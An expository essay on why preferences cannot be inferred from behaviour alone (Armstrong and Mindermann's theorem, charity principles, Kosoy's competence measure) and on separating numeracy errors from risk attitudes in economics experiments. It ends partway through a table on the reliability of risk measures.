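A woman picks tea over coffee every morning. The obvious explanation is that she wants tea and chooses well. But she could also want coffee and always pick the drink she likes less by mistake, or have no preference and pick tea out of habit. All three explanations predict that she will keep picking tea, so watching more mornings won't help anyone decide between them.

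Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that people choose well apart from some noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) concluded that without this assumption, behaviour alone doesn't narrow down a person's goals at all, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't fix this.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

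Their argument treats the planner, which here includes any false beliefs, as a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π. A planner and a reward are a compatible pair if together they produce the behaviour that the observer sees:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible. He knows the woman's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and he knows exactly how her environment works.

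Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward *R*, some planner produces π when given *R*. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives, so that *p(R)* = π for every *R*. The choice of planner is almost as unrestricted, since any planner that can produce π does so for some reward.

The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say themselves, but it is hard to get around. An observer who reasons with probabilities needs to know how likely the behaviour is under each reward:

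$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

He can't calculate this until he supplies *P(p)*, the probability he gave each planner before he watched her. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and he gives a 90 per cent chance to a planner that picks the drink she wants and 10 per cent to one that picks the other. If she picks tea on the first morning, he is 90 per cent sure that she wants tea, and he is still 90 per cent sure after she has picked it on ten thousand mornings. If he had swapped the two planners' probabilities, he would be 90 per cent sure that she wants coffee.

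An analyst can't separate a person's goals from her errors by watching her in a different environment, such as the building with the broken lift, because the policy already lists what she would do in every environment. The same method can work for potential shaping.

### Why better predictions don't help

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the problem in a 2015 blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress on this version.

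Christiano argued that a machine needs only an accurate model of a person to match her. To do better than her, it must also identify which parts of her behaviour to drop, and a model can be accurate without identifying them, as with the app that predicted a customer's choice of loan. What the machine does differently therefore depends on the model of her errors. Christiano accepted that a crude error model works for a narrow task like driving from one place to another, but doubted that it would work for designing a city. He also warned that a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would probably be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants an assistant to pursue.

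Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video service in which this matters. Each user had five numbers for preferences, such as genre, and five for irrational weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user watched a video to the end was

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

where Δ*ᴿ* is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ*ᵖ* is the distance between the video and the user's weaknesses. The formula treats both distances in the same way, so a viewing record can't show which of the ten numbers are the preferences.

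The difference matters to users. A system that knew all ten numbers and maximised viewing got people to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but it left them worse off than if they had not watched, with an average reward of about −2.4 where other activities count as zero. A system that chose videos by preferences alone got people to finish only 46 per cent, but their average reward was about +3.

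### How badly a guess can go

Suppose a robot serves the woman her drink, and the right drink is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. The robot's regret is the difference between the best possible result and the one it achieves. If it always serves tea and she wants coffee, its regret is 2, the maximum possible. If it chooses by tossing a coin, she gets 0 on average, so its average regret is 1 whichever drink she wants.

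No strategy can guarantee less than that. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which states that for any policy π the robot might follow,

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\text{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Some reward function makes the robot's regret at least half the largest possible regret. Observing the person first doesn't improve this guarantee, because every reward function is still compatible with the observed behaviour. But this is a worst-case bound, and it doesn't measure how likely the worst case is. Most people would rather have a robot that assumes they like what they order than one that chooses at random.

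*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related bound for systems that learn from an archive of someone's past. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions, any procedure will fail at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive is. The paper adds that reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can resolve the ambiguity.

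In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, asking the woman what she wants does not by itself separate her goals from her errors, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour. A coffee lover who does everything backwards would also say "tea". The answer helps only if the observer assumes that she knows what she wants and says so truthfully.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

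A coffee lover who fails every morning seems a needlessly complicated explanation, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise it with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given description. A very short program can output a million nines, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program.

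They then describe three degenerate pairs, which fit any behaviour while explaining nothing about it.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
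| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid everything she does |

The greedy pair looks sensible for a single choice of drink, but applying it to her whole life implies that she wanted to make all her typing errors and miss every train she missed.

These pairs are also nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Take the simplest compatible pair, *p*\* and *R*\*. Running *p*\* on *R*\* produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If those lines have length *c*, then

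$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le K(p^*,R^*)+c$$

A separate result concerns the sign of the reward. Define the planner −*p* as the one that does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. The reversed pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, which makes it about as simple as the original. A machine that adopted the reversed reward would try to give the woman the opposite of everything she wants.

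Ordinary people with opposite rewards can also make the same choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he does hold them. One reward is the exact negative of the other, and in each case she acts sensibly given what she believes.

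This trick matters for an assistant because it would detach the reward from the planner and pursue it by its own methods, so the reward's sign would decide whether the assistant helps or harms. A sceptic could object that the same trick works on any theory. For example, a physicist could reverse the sign of a force along with the rule for how bodies respond to it, and every prediction would stay the same. But the reversal is harmless in physics because physicists always use the force and the rule together.

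### What remains a conjecture

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest explanation, but the reasonable pair could still be the simplest. If it were, and a degenerate pair needed 100 more bits of code, a strict simplicity prior would favour the reasonable pair by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need to add a conjecture that the reasonable pair (one that agrees with human judgements about rationality) is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs. They can't prove this because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable pair, and finding one would probably solve the original problem.

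They argue for it partly on the grounds that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail. It has to imply how far a person falls short of her own goals in every situation. In one well-known experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable pair has to give the size of that effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, since under them the woman either never makes a mistake or makes the same one at every step.

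This shows only that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the simplest pairs. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might work by representing what people want and how they go wrong. The reasonable pair would then be as simple as any other.

A better argument is that a reasonable pair contains information that behaviour doesn't. Judgements about rationality differ between cultures and individuals, and within one person. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox in 1974, the participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing the other side. So an observer who knew a person's whole policy would still have to decide whose standard of rationality to apply. This argument is strong for disputed cases but weaker for the many cases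 on which almost everyone agrees, because a short rule might cover those.

Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long searched for such a rule without success. They call this "indicative" rather than a proof, but it may be weaker evidence than that, since physicists haven't finished their search for simple laws either.

The conjecture is still plausible, mainly because evolution did not build the brain as a reward function with a planner attached. The shortest program for human behaviour probably has some other structure, and anyone who wanted a planner and a reward would have to add them. Even if the conjecture were false, the reversed-sign problem would remain.

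### Does the result depend on the programming language?

A program that is short in one language can be long in another. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is enormously long. The lengths of the shortest programs for a pair in two languages never differ by more than the length of a translator between them, but the translator can be arbitrarily long.

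The results therefore apply only to languages in which a few operations are short to write, such as running a planner on a reward, wrapping a policy in one of the degenerate forms, or inserting minus signs. Ordinary programming languages easily meet this condition. To avoid the result, a designer would have to build the difference between a want and a mistake into the language itself, which amounts to supplying the missing assumption by hand.

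*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that "simplicity" is vague and asks whether choosing a hypothesis for its simplicity leads to good decisions. Simplicity does badly by that standard here, because two almost equally simple pairs lead to opposite actions.

Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well may not penalise the greedy pair. Its planner would seem to have to run the whole policy once for every possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner able to read the reward's code can avoid this repetition. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

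### Charity and normative assumptions

People constantly infer each other's goals, and often agree about them. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) take this as a reason to expect that machines can learn what users intend in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, though they accept that inverse reinforcement learning is impossible in full generality. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can even recognise a goal from a failed attempt. Their program does something similar by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again.

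This success doesn't contradict the theorem, which also applies to human observers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone.

Philosophers of language reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes W. V. Quine's thought experiment about a translator who knows nothing of a language and can only watch its speakers. Quine argued that no single translation would be the correct one. His student Donald Davidson held that an interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the speaker is largely rational and that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity.

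Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his body and how they would behave in other circumstances, and asked how she could work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Even with all these facts, Lewis relied on principles of charity and rationality. Roughly, the interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that she would have in his place, and choose ones that make sense of what he does. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later called the question "unduly individualistic" because Karl isn't the only one of his kind. But knowing about other people doesn't determine the sign of the reward, since the reversed pair fits everyone else equally well.

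The principle of charity settles the case of the tea drinker, because the alternative is to believe that she chooses the wrong drink every day of her life. It is less helpful with the student who watches television every evening instead of writing her essay, because it doesn't specify how much error to allow. A very charitable interpreter would conclude that she prefers television, and a slightly less charitable one that she wants to write and lacks self-control.

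Armstrong and Mindermann call a belief a "normative assumption" if it is about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, and can't be learned from observation. Gorman and Armstrong give the everyday example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values outrank tastes when the two conflict. They compare such assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning, and think a complete list would be too long to write by hand.

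Suppose a waiter brings the tea drinker a coffee by mistake, and she grimaces and sends it back. Under the reversed pair, she loves coffee and does everything backwards. An observer who assumes that people grimace at things they dislike can reject that explanation. The assumption wouldn't rule out a pair in which she is sensible about drinks and reversed about everything else, but that pair is longer because it has to specify an exception. A preference for simpler explanations may therefore start to help once a few normative assumptions are in place. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for something like this, though nobody knows how many assumptions would be enough.

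Some of the information needed to separate goals from errors might come from human writing. Leike and colleagues suggested that a system that had already learned concepts such as fairness and theory of mind might need much less instruction about what a user wants. Other information might come from looking inside the person. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she judged her chances by the cards or by Bob's manner. That works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled at all.

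### Assuming that people are competent

The most promising normative assumption may be that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses a weak version, which assumes only that a person who is still learning will have an average shortfall from the best choice that shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify her preferred action in each situation, but in general can't tell how she ranks the rest. If he assumes that she chooses according to a softmax, he can also bound the error in his estimate of the whole reward. But the paper notes that a perfect softmax chooser would have to estimate the value of every action exactly, which people can't do.

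An observer also can't always infer a competent agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI system whose goal the observer knows and which always acts optimally given its beliefs. In their medical example, the system has learned exactly how two treatments work in ordinary patients. The observer still can't predict which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, because two sets of beliefs fit all the data equally well. Under one, the first treatment succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. Under the other, the first succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. In other cases the data rule out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for this.

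Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has tried to turn competence into a replacement for plain simplicity. Kosoy (2023), in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, proposes scoring each candidate goal *U* by

$$\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U)$$

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that achieves *U* at least as well as the person does. A goal scores highly if it is short to state but any policy that matches the person's success at it is long. This deals with the degenerate pairs. The goal "do exactly what she does" takes as long to state as her policy, so it scores about zero. A reward of zero also scores badly, because doing nothing achieves it just as well. The same is true of a reversed goal if the person does so badly at it that a very short program could match her.

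In this simple version of the proposal, a strong chess player could get a low score for the goal of winning, because a program that searches every possible game is short, even though it would never finish in practice. Kosoy regards this version as a toy model and expects a realistic one to count computing time. She also conjectured that a perfectly competent agent's goal is essentially unique, but readers found counterexamples, one of which changes what happens after an action that the agent never takes. Kosoy has marked the original conjecture as false and thinks that other versions might hold.

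The method also cannot identify the tea drinker's goal, because picking the same drink every morning takes no skill and so no goal scores well. A smoker who has wanted to quit for twenty years is very good at obtaining cigarettes and bad at quitting, so a measure that rewards competence would assign him the goal of obtaining cigarettes. Kosoy acknowledges that the method can probably identify a goal precisely only when the person already pursues it almost perfectly, which leaves little to improve. For everyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully.

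## Can limited numeracy be told apart from an attitude to risk?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for any kind of error. Difficulty with numbers is a more specific problem with partly predictable effects, so researchers have a better chance of telling it apart from a dislike of risk.

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a price list. Each row offers a choice between a safer and a riskier lottery, and the riskier one gets better from row to row. A careful person starts with the safer lottery and switches once, and the number of safe choices serves as the measure of risk aversion. Suppose a woman who is indifferent to risk should make 4 safe choices on a ten-row list. If she answers 40 per cent of the rows at random, she will average 4.4 and look risk-averse. On a ten-row list where she should make 6 safe choices, she will average 5.6 and look risk-seeking.

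In general, if a careful person with her attitude would make *n* safe choices and she answers a share *e* of the rows at random, her expected number is

$$n+e\,(5-n)$$

Random answers therefore pull the count towards 5, the middle of the list. This can look like caution or boldness, depending on how the researcher designed the list.

### The same people on two lists

Several experiments had found that people with higher cognitive ability were less averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that random answers produced this result. They gave a large sample of Danish adults two lists of choices, designed so that random answers would raise measured risk aversion on one list and lower it on the other.

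Andersson and colleagues describe the lists in a 2013 working paper on the experiment. In the first, the safer lottery paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns with equal probability, and the riskier one paid either 5 crowns or a prize that rose from 60 to 220 from row to row. The second list, a year later, had different payoffs, so a risk-neutral person would switch to the riskier lottery at the sixth row instead of the third.

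The sample's average risk aversion corresponds to an α of about 0.75 in the power function. A careful person with that α would make 3 safe choices on the first list and 6 on the second. Someone with the same α who answered 40 per cent of the rows at random would average 3.8 and 5.6, and so would look more risk-averse on the first list and less risk-averse on the second.

The participants' choices followed this pattern. They also took a test with 20 symbol puzzles, and those with higher scores made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of –0.07) but more on the second (0.11). The sign also reversed among the 905 people whom the researchers could compare on both lists. A real link between ability and risk aversion should have had the same sign on both lists. The correlations were small, though. A score one standard deviation higher went with a difference of at most 0.2 safe choices.

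Andersson and colleagues also fitted a model to the combined data. It gives the probability of choosing the safer lottery as

$$P(\text{safe})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta EU}{\tau\mu}\right)$$

Here Δ*EU* is the safer lottery's advantage in expected utility, μ adjusts for the range of utilities in that row, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A higher noise parameter τ means less consistent choices. High scorers seemed slightly less risk-averse when only risk aversion could vary with ability. When τ could vary too, that relationship halved and was no longer statistically significant, while high scorers clearly made less noisy choices.

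The reversal between the lists is better evidence than the fitted model. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, the model's estimates are still consistent with a coefficient of risk aversion that is 0.12 lower for someone who scores ten points higher. That difference is about half the sample average of 0.25.

Other studies support the same conclusion. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible association between cognitive ability and risk aversion. They could explain the correlations in individual studies by how each task classified random choices. Most risk-taking tasks classify someone who chooses at random as risk-seeking.

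The distinction matters for policy. Andersson and colleagues give the example of stock market investing. People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to invest, even when they have similar wealth and education. If they stay out because they dislike risk more than other people do, there is no obvious reason to encourage them to buy shares, but if they stay out by mistake, financial education or simpler products could make them better off.

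### Testing and training numeracy

Cognitive ability is not the same as numeracy, and the symbol puzzles required no arithmetic. Andersson and colleagues got similar results with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is closer to numeracy. One of its three questions asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together and the bat costs a dollar more. (The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10.)

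Numeracy may also affect how people weight probabilities. Swanson's undergraduate thesis, *Estimating Probability Risk Preferences* (2016), estimated that the weighting curve is less curved for people with higher numeracy. Numerate people may understand probabilities better, which would explain this result, but random answers can also produce it.

Suppose a woman states how much a lottery is worth to her on a scale from 0 to 25 dollars. If she cares only about average payoffs, she should value a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars at 2.50, and a 90 per cent chance at 22.50. But if she picks a random value from the scale a fifth of the time, her answers will average 4.50 and 20.50. A researcher who took these averages as her true valuations would wrongly conclude that she treats 10 per cent like 18 per cent and 90 per cent like 82 per cent, which is the inverse-S pattern of prospect theory.

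An experiment that changes people's numeracy could provide stronger evidence than these correlations. In *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) randomly assigned online participants to practise either estimating sums and differences or remembering the order of squares in a grid. The training took six sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, and the researchers analysed the 321 people who completed it. Those who practised estimating averaged about 3.9 out of 7 on a test of probabilities and percentages, compared with 3.4 for the memory group, but did no better than that group on a separate arithmetic test.

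Chesney and colleagues then asked participants to estimate various risks and checked for inconsistencies, such as rating a burglary more likely in the next year than in the next five years. They report that numeracy training made such inconsistencies less common, but the evidence is weak. On one measure, the numeracy groups had an average inconsistency of 0.33 and the memory group 0.42, a difference that was not quite significant. On the other, the difference was significant, but the printed averages show more inconsistency after numeracy training, which contradicts the text.

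This experiment doesn't show whether training changes attitudes to risk. It included tasks about the attractiveness of bets and about framing, but numeracy did not predict answers to either in the expected way, so the researchers did not use either task to test the training.

### Risk aversion from imprecise numbers

Random answers can make a person look cautious or bold, depending on the task. The economists Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford propose that an imprecise sense of numbers can also make people consistently cautious. In their model, a person wants the highest average payoff but has only a rough sense of how large each amount is.

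The model assumes that the brain represents an amount *X* as a noisy signal *r*, centred on the logarithm of *X* and with a standard deviation of ν. The person combines this signal with her expectations about what amounts are likely, whose logarithms have a standard deviation of σ. Her best estimate of the amount is then

$$\hat X=A\,e^{kr},\qquad k=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

where *A* is the same for every amount. If her perception is perfect, *k* is 1. The noisier it is, the lower *k* becomes, and the more she pulls each estimate towards a typical amount. This makes large payoffs seem closer to small ones than they are. The probability that she chooses a chance *p* of winning *X* over a certain amount *C* is

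$$P(\text{gamble})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(X/C)-\frac{1}{k}\ln(1/p)}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right)$$

She is equally likely to choose either option when *X/C* equals (1/*p*) to the power 1/*k*. Suppose she can have 40 dollars for certain or flip a coin for a larger prize. With perfect perception, she would prefer the flip if the prize exceeded 80 dollars. The prize would have to exceed 86 dollars with a *k* of 0.9 and 127 dollars with a *k* of 0.6, so she would look averse to risk even though she doesn't dislike it.

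Her choices between such options can't show whether this explanation is right. A power utility function with α equal to *k* gives the same indifference point for every prize and probability. If the noise in that model also depends on the ratio between the amounts, all the choice probabilities are the same too. Researchers therefore need to measure her perception of numbers in a task without risk.

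In a brain-imaging study, 64 participants judged which of two clouds of coins contained more coins while they were in the scanner. The researchers used activity in the parietal cortex to infer which of six quantities a participant was looking at, and were right 24 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by chance. They also estimated how precisely each person's brain represented the quantities. Outside the scanner, participants chose between certain payoffs and larger, risky ones.

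People with more precise representations in the parietal cortex made more consistent choices and were less averse to risk. Participants were also more averse to risk when the payoffs appeared as clouds of coins than as numerals, as the model predicts. This comparison is especially useful because the same people chose between similar payoffs in both formats. But it doesn't rule out a role for preferences, because a cloud of coins also makes the size of the prize uncertain, which a person might dislike.

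The meta-analysis by Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues is evidence against a broad version of this account. If people with higher cognitive ability also perceive amounts more precisely, they should be less averse to risk, but the meta-analysis found no such association. The account could still be right if the precision of number perception is largely unrelated to what general ability tests measure.

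### Lotteries without the risk

Another approach is to remove the risk from a lottery but keep the calculation. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes. In one lottery, 90 boxes contained 25 dollars each and 10 were empty. Participants valued both the lottery, which paid the contents of one box chosen at random, and its "mirror", which paid the average of all 100 boxes, or 22.50 dollars for certain. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

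In Oprea's main experiment, 184 online participants each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. On average, they overvalued small chances of gains and undervalued large chances, and did the opposite for losses. They made similar errors with the mirrors, which involved no uncertainty. When the boxes contained both gains and losses, they also appeared loss-averse, even with mirrors that could not lose them money at the relevant choices. People who made larger errors with the mirrors tended to value the lotteries further from their average payoffs. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of valuing lotteries.

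Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025, and Simonsohn summarised their critique on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the quarter who made none, the median valuation was close to the true value for the mirrors but followed prospect theory for the lotteries.

The critics also found that 21 per cent of participants valued at least one prospect above another that was clearly better, such as a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars above a 90 per cent chance of the same prize. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, 12 per cent did so, compared with about 3 per cent of participants in earlier experiments. Simonsohn argues that some participants mistook the mirrors for lotteries and others answered carelessly.

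Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each wrong answer before continuing. By the last question, the error rate for mirrors had fallen by more than half. Using the mean instead of the median, he also shows that even participants with no comprehension errors misvalued the mirrors in the direction of prospect theory. About 75 per cent of departures from the true value were in that direction. The correlation between errors in valuing mirrors and behaviour on lotteries was above 0.5, and similar for participants with no comprehension errors.

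The mean and the median can both describe the same data accurately. If 80 per cent of people value a mirror correctly and 20 per cent choose at random, the median valuation will be correct and the mean will be wrong. So the critics' result suggests that most people who understood the task could value mirrors correctly, and Oprea's suggests that the rest tended to err in the same direction.

But random answers would also tend in that direction. The true value of a 10 per cent mirror is 2.50 dollars, and a random number between 0 and 25 has a 90 per cent chance of being higher. For a 25 per cent mirror, the chance is 75 per cent. The same holds in reverse for large probabilities, so random answers would match prospect theory about 82 per cent of the time across these tasks. Oprea's figure of 75 per cent is therefore not evidence of anything more systematic than guessing. The correlation between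 lotteries and mirrors could also arise because some people answer both carelessly.

Oprea accepts that random answers could explain the pattern, and says in a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, that what Simonsohn calls measurement error is exactly what the mirrors were meant to measure. Both sides agree that careless valuations don't reveal attitudes to risk, but they disagree about how much of the earlier evidence for prospect theory came from such valuations. The critics have the stronger argument on this point, because incoherent answers were about six times as common in Oprea's experiments as in the earlier ones.

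Simple choices between two options can help settle the question, because random answers then push the results towards an even split rather than towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. According to Data Colada, Wu ran such an experiment with lotteries and mirrors. Participants took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, as prospect theory predicts, but not with mirrors. The lottery results did not fit the theory perfectly, since only about half of the participants chose the 10 per cent lottery.

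Wakker (2025) makes a different criticism in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*. He accepts that people can misvalue riskless prospects in the ways Oprea describes, but argues that this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory partly on how people perceive things like brightness and temperature, and never claimed that the resulting choices were rational. Wakker thinks readers misunderstood Oprea because Oprea uses "preference" only for what is good for a person by their own standards, while economists usually use it for whatever people choose.

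Oprea's shorter response agrees that prospect theory can describe people's choices even if those choices come from mental shortcuts. But that possibility undermines using the theory's parameters to measure what people want.

### Designs that could separate the two

Researchers can detect random answers by giving people price lists with different neutral points. On the two Danish lists, a careful person with an α of 0.75 makes 3 more safe choices on the second list than on the first. Someone who answers 40 per cent of the rows at random makes only 1.8 more on average. Andersson and colleagues found a larger increase between the lists among people with higher cognitive ability.

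But one pair of lists is not enough to judge an individual. The random answerer's gap would have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so she could easily have a gap of 3 by chance. With ten pairs, the standard deviation of her average gap would fall to about 0.6. Even ten pairs would not reveal someone who makes the same miscalculation every time.

Mirrors can reveal consistent miscalculations. If a woman undervalues both a lottery and its mirror by 4 dollars, miscalculation could explain all of her apparent risk aversion, but it probably can't if she undervalues only the lottery. Banki and colleagues therefore subtracted each person's errors on mirrors from their departures from expected value on lotteries. Participants with no comprehension errors still showed a pattern consistent with prospect theory after the subtraction. Oprea points out that the remaining effects were small compared with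 the original ones.

The subtraction works only if people understand that mirrors involve no risk and find them exactly as hard to value as lotteries. It removes some of their real attitude to risk if they mistake mirrors for lotteries, and it leaves some arithmetic errors in the result if lotteries are harder to value. Oprea thinks lotteries may well be harder, because other research suggests that people reason less well when a problem involves uncertainty.

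Another option is to do the arithmetic for people. A researcher could tell the woman that a coin flip for 100 dollars pays 50 on average and see whether she still prefers 40 for certain. If she changes her mind, she may have miscalculated before. But she may also take the information as a hint to choose the higher average. The researcher would therefore need to present it neutrally and check whether people with good numeracy change their choices too.

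A randomised experiment could combine these methods by training some people in numeracy and then giving everyone balanced price lists and mirrors. If training improved their valuations of mirrors and made their choices more consistent but left their average caution unchanged, this would be good evidence that numeracy and risk attitude are separate. The training would probably have to be more effective than Chesney and colleagues' six sessions, which raised scores by less than half a point on a seven-point test. A gain that small may not affect many choices.

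The two causes can also be connected. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues mention that people with lower cognitive ability may avoid risk because they don't trust themselves to judge it. Someone who knows she is bad at calculating odds may be sensible to turn down a gamble she can't evaluate. Her caution would be consistent across price lists, so it would appear in a fitted model as an attitude to risk, but it might disappear if an adviser worked through the numbers with her.

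## Do fitted risk parameters hold across tasks and years?

Suppose an adviser has worked through the numbers with the woman and she still prefers the sure 40 dollars to the coin flip. The adviser fits a curvature parameter to her choices and wants to use it to recommend a pension fund. If the parameter changes with the task, it reflects the task as much as the person, so using it this way makes sense only if the same value would describe her in decisions that look nothing like a coin flip. It would also have to describe her next year.

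Psychologists check stability over time with retest reliability, the correlation between people's scores on the same measure on two occasions. They check consistency across tasks with convergent validity, the extent to which different measures of the same supposed trait correlate with one another.

### One utility function, five tasks

Even the average level of risk aversion depends on how researchers measure it. *Eliciting risk attitudes* (Crosetto, 2025) lists the exponents that Crosetto and Antonio Filippin published in 2015 after fitting the same power utility function to five common tasks. The table gives the estimates for men, and its last column converts each exponent into the guaranteed amount that would be as good as a coin flip for 100 dollars.

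| Task | Fitted exponent α | Value of the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Ten choices on a price list | 0.43 | 20 dollars |
| One pick from a set of even-chance gambles | 0.69 | 37 dollars |
| Opening boxes, one of which wipes out the winnings | 0.70 | 37 dollars |
| Dividing money between keeping and investing | 0.86 | 45 dollars |
| Inflating a balloon that may burst | 1.13 | 54 dollars |

Someone with the exponent from the price list would gladly take 40 dollars instead of the coin flip, while someone with the exponent from the investment task would turn the money down. Crosetto simulated 100,000 people with known exponents on four tasks and found that the way the tasks work explained some of the differences between them, but not the result of the investment task.

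An adviser could work with averages that differ between tasks if people ranked in the same order of caution on every task. A client who was more cautious than others on one task would then be more cautious on all of them, and the adviser would only need to adjust the scale.

### How far the measures agree

The largest collection of evidence on this comes from Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They pooled long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of three kinds: self-ratings of willingness to take risks, reports of risky habits such as smoking, and tasks in which people choose between gambles or similar options. To separate noise from real change, they modelled the correlation between two sessions *t* years apart as

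$$r(t)=R\,\bigl[1-c\,(1-s^{t})\bigr]$$

Here *R* is reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. *c* is the part of that share that can change, and *s* is how well the changeable part persists from one year to the next. The estimated *R* was 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for reported habits and only 0.25 for choice tasks, even though most tasks contained several choices and most self-ratings were a single question.

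At *t* = 0 the formula reduces to *R*, so 0.25 is the correlation to expect if people repeated a task before they had time to change. This means about three-quarters of the variance in their scores is noise.

Noise also limits how well two measures can agree. If their reliabilities are *R*₁ and *R*₂, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

If two tasks measure exactly the same trait but each has a reliability of 0.25, their observed correlation will be 0.25, even though their true correlation is 1. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the more cautious half on one task then has a 58 per cent chance of being in the more cautious half on the other, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Even a perfect measure of the trait could not correlate above 0.5 with either task.

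The next table compares this limit with the average correlations that Bagaïni and colleagues found.

| Pair of measures | Average correlation | Highest possible at these reliabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two choice tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 |
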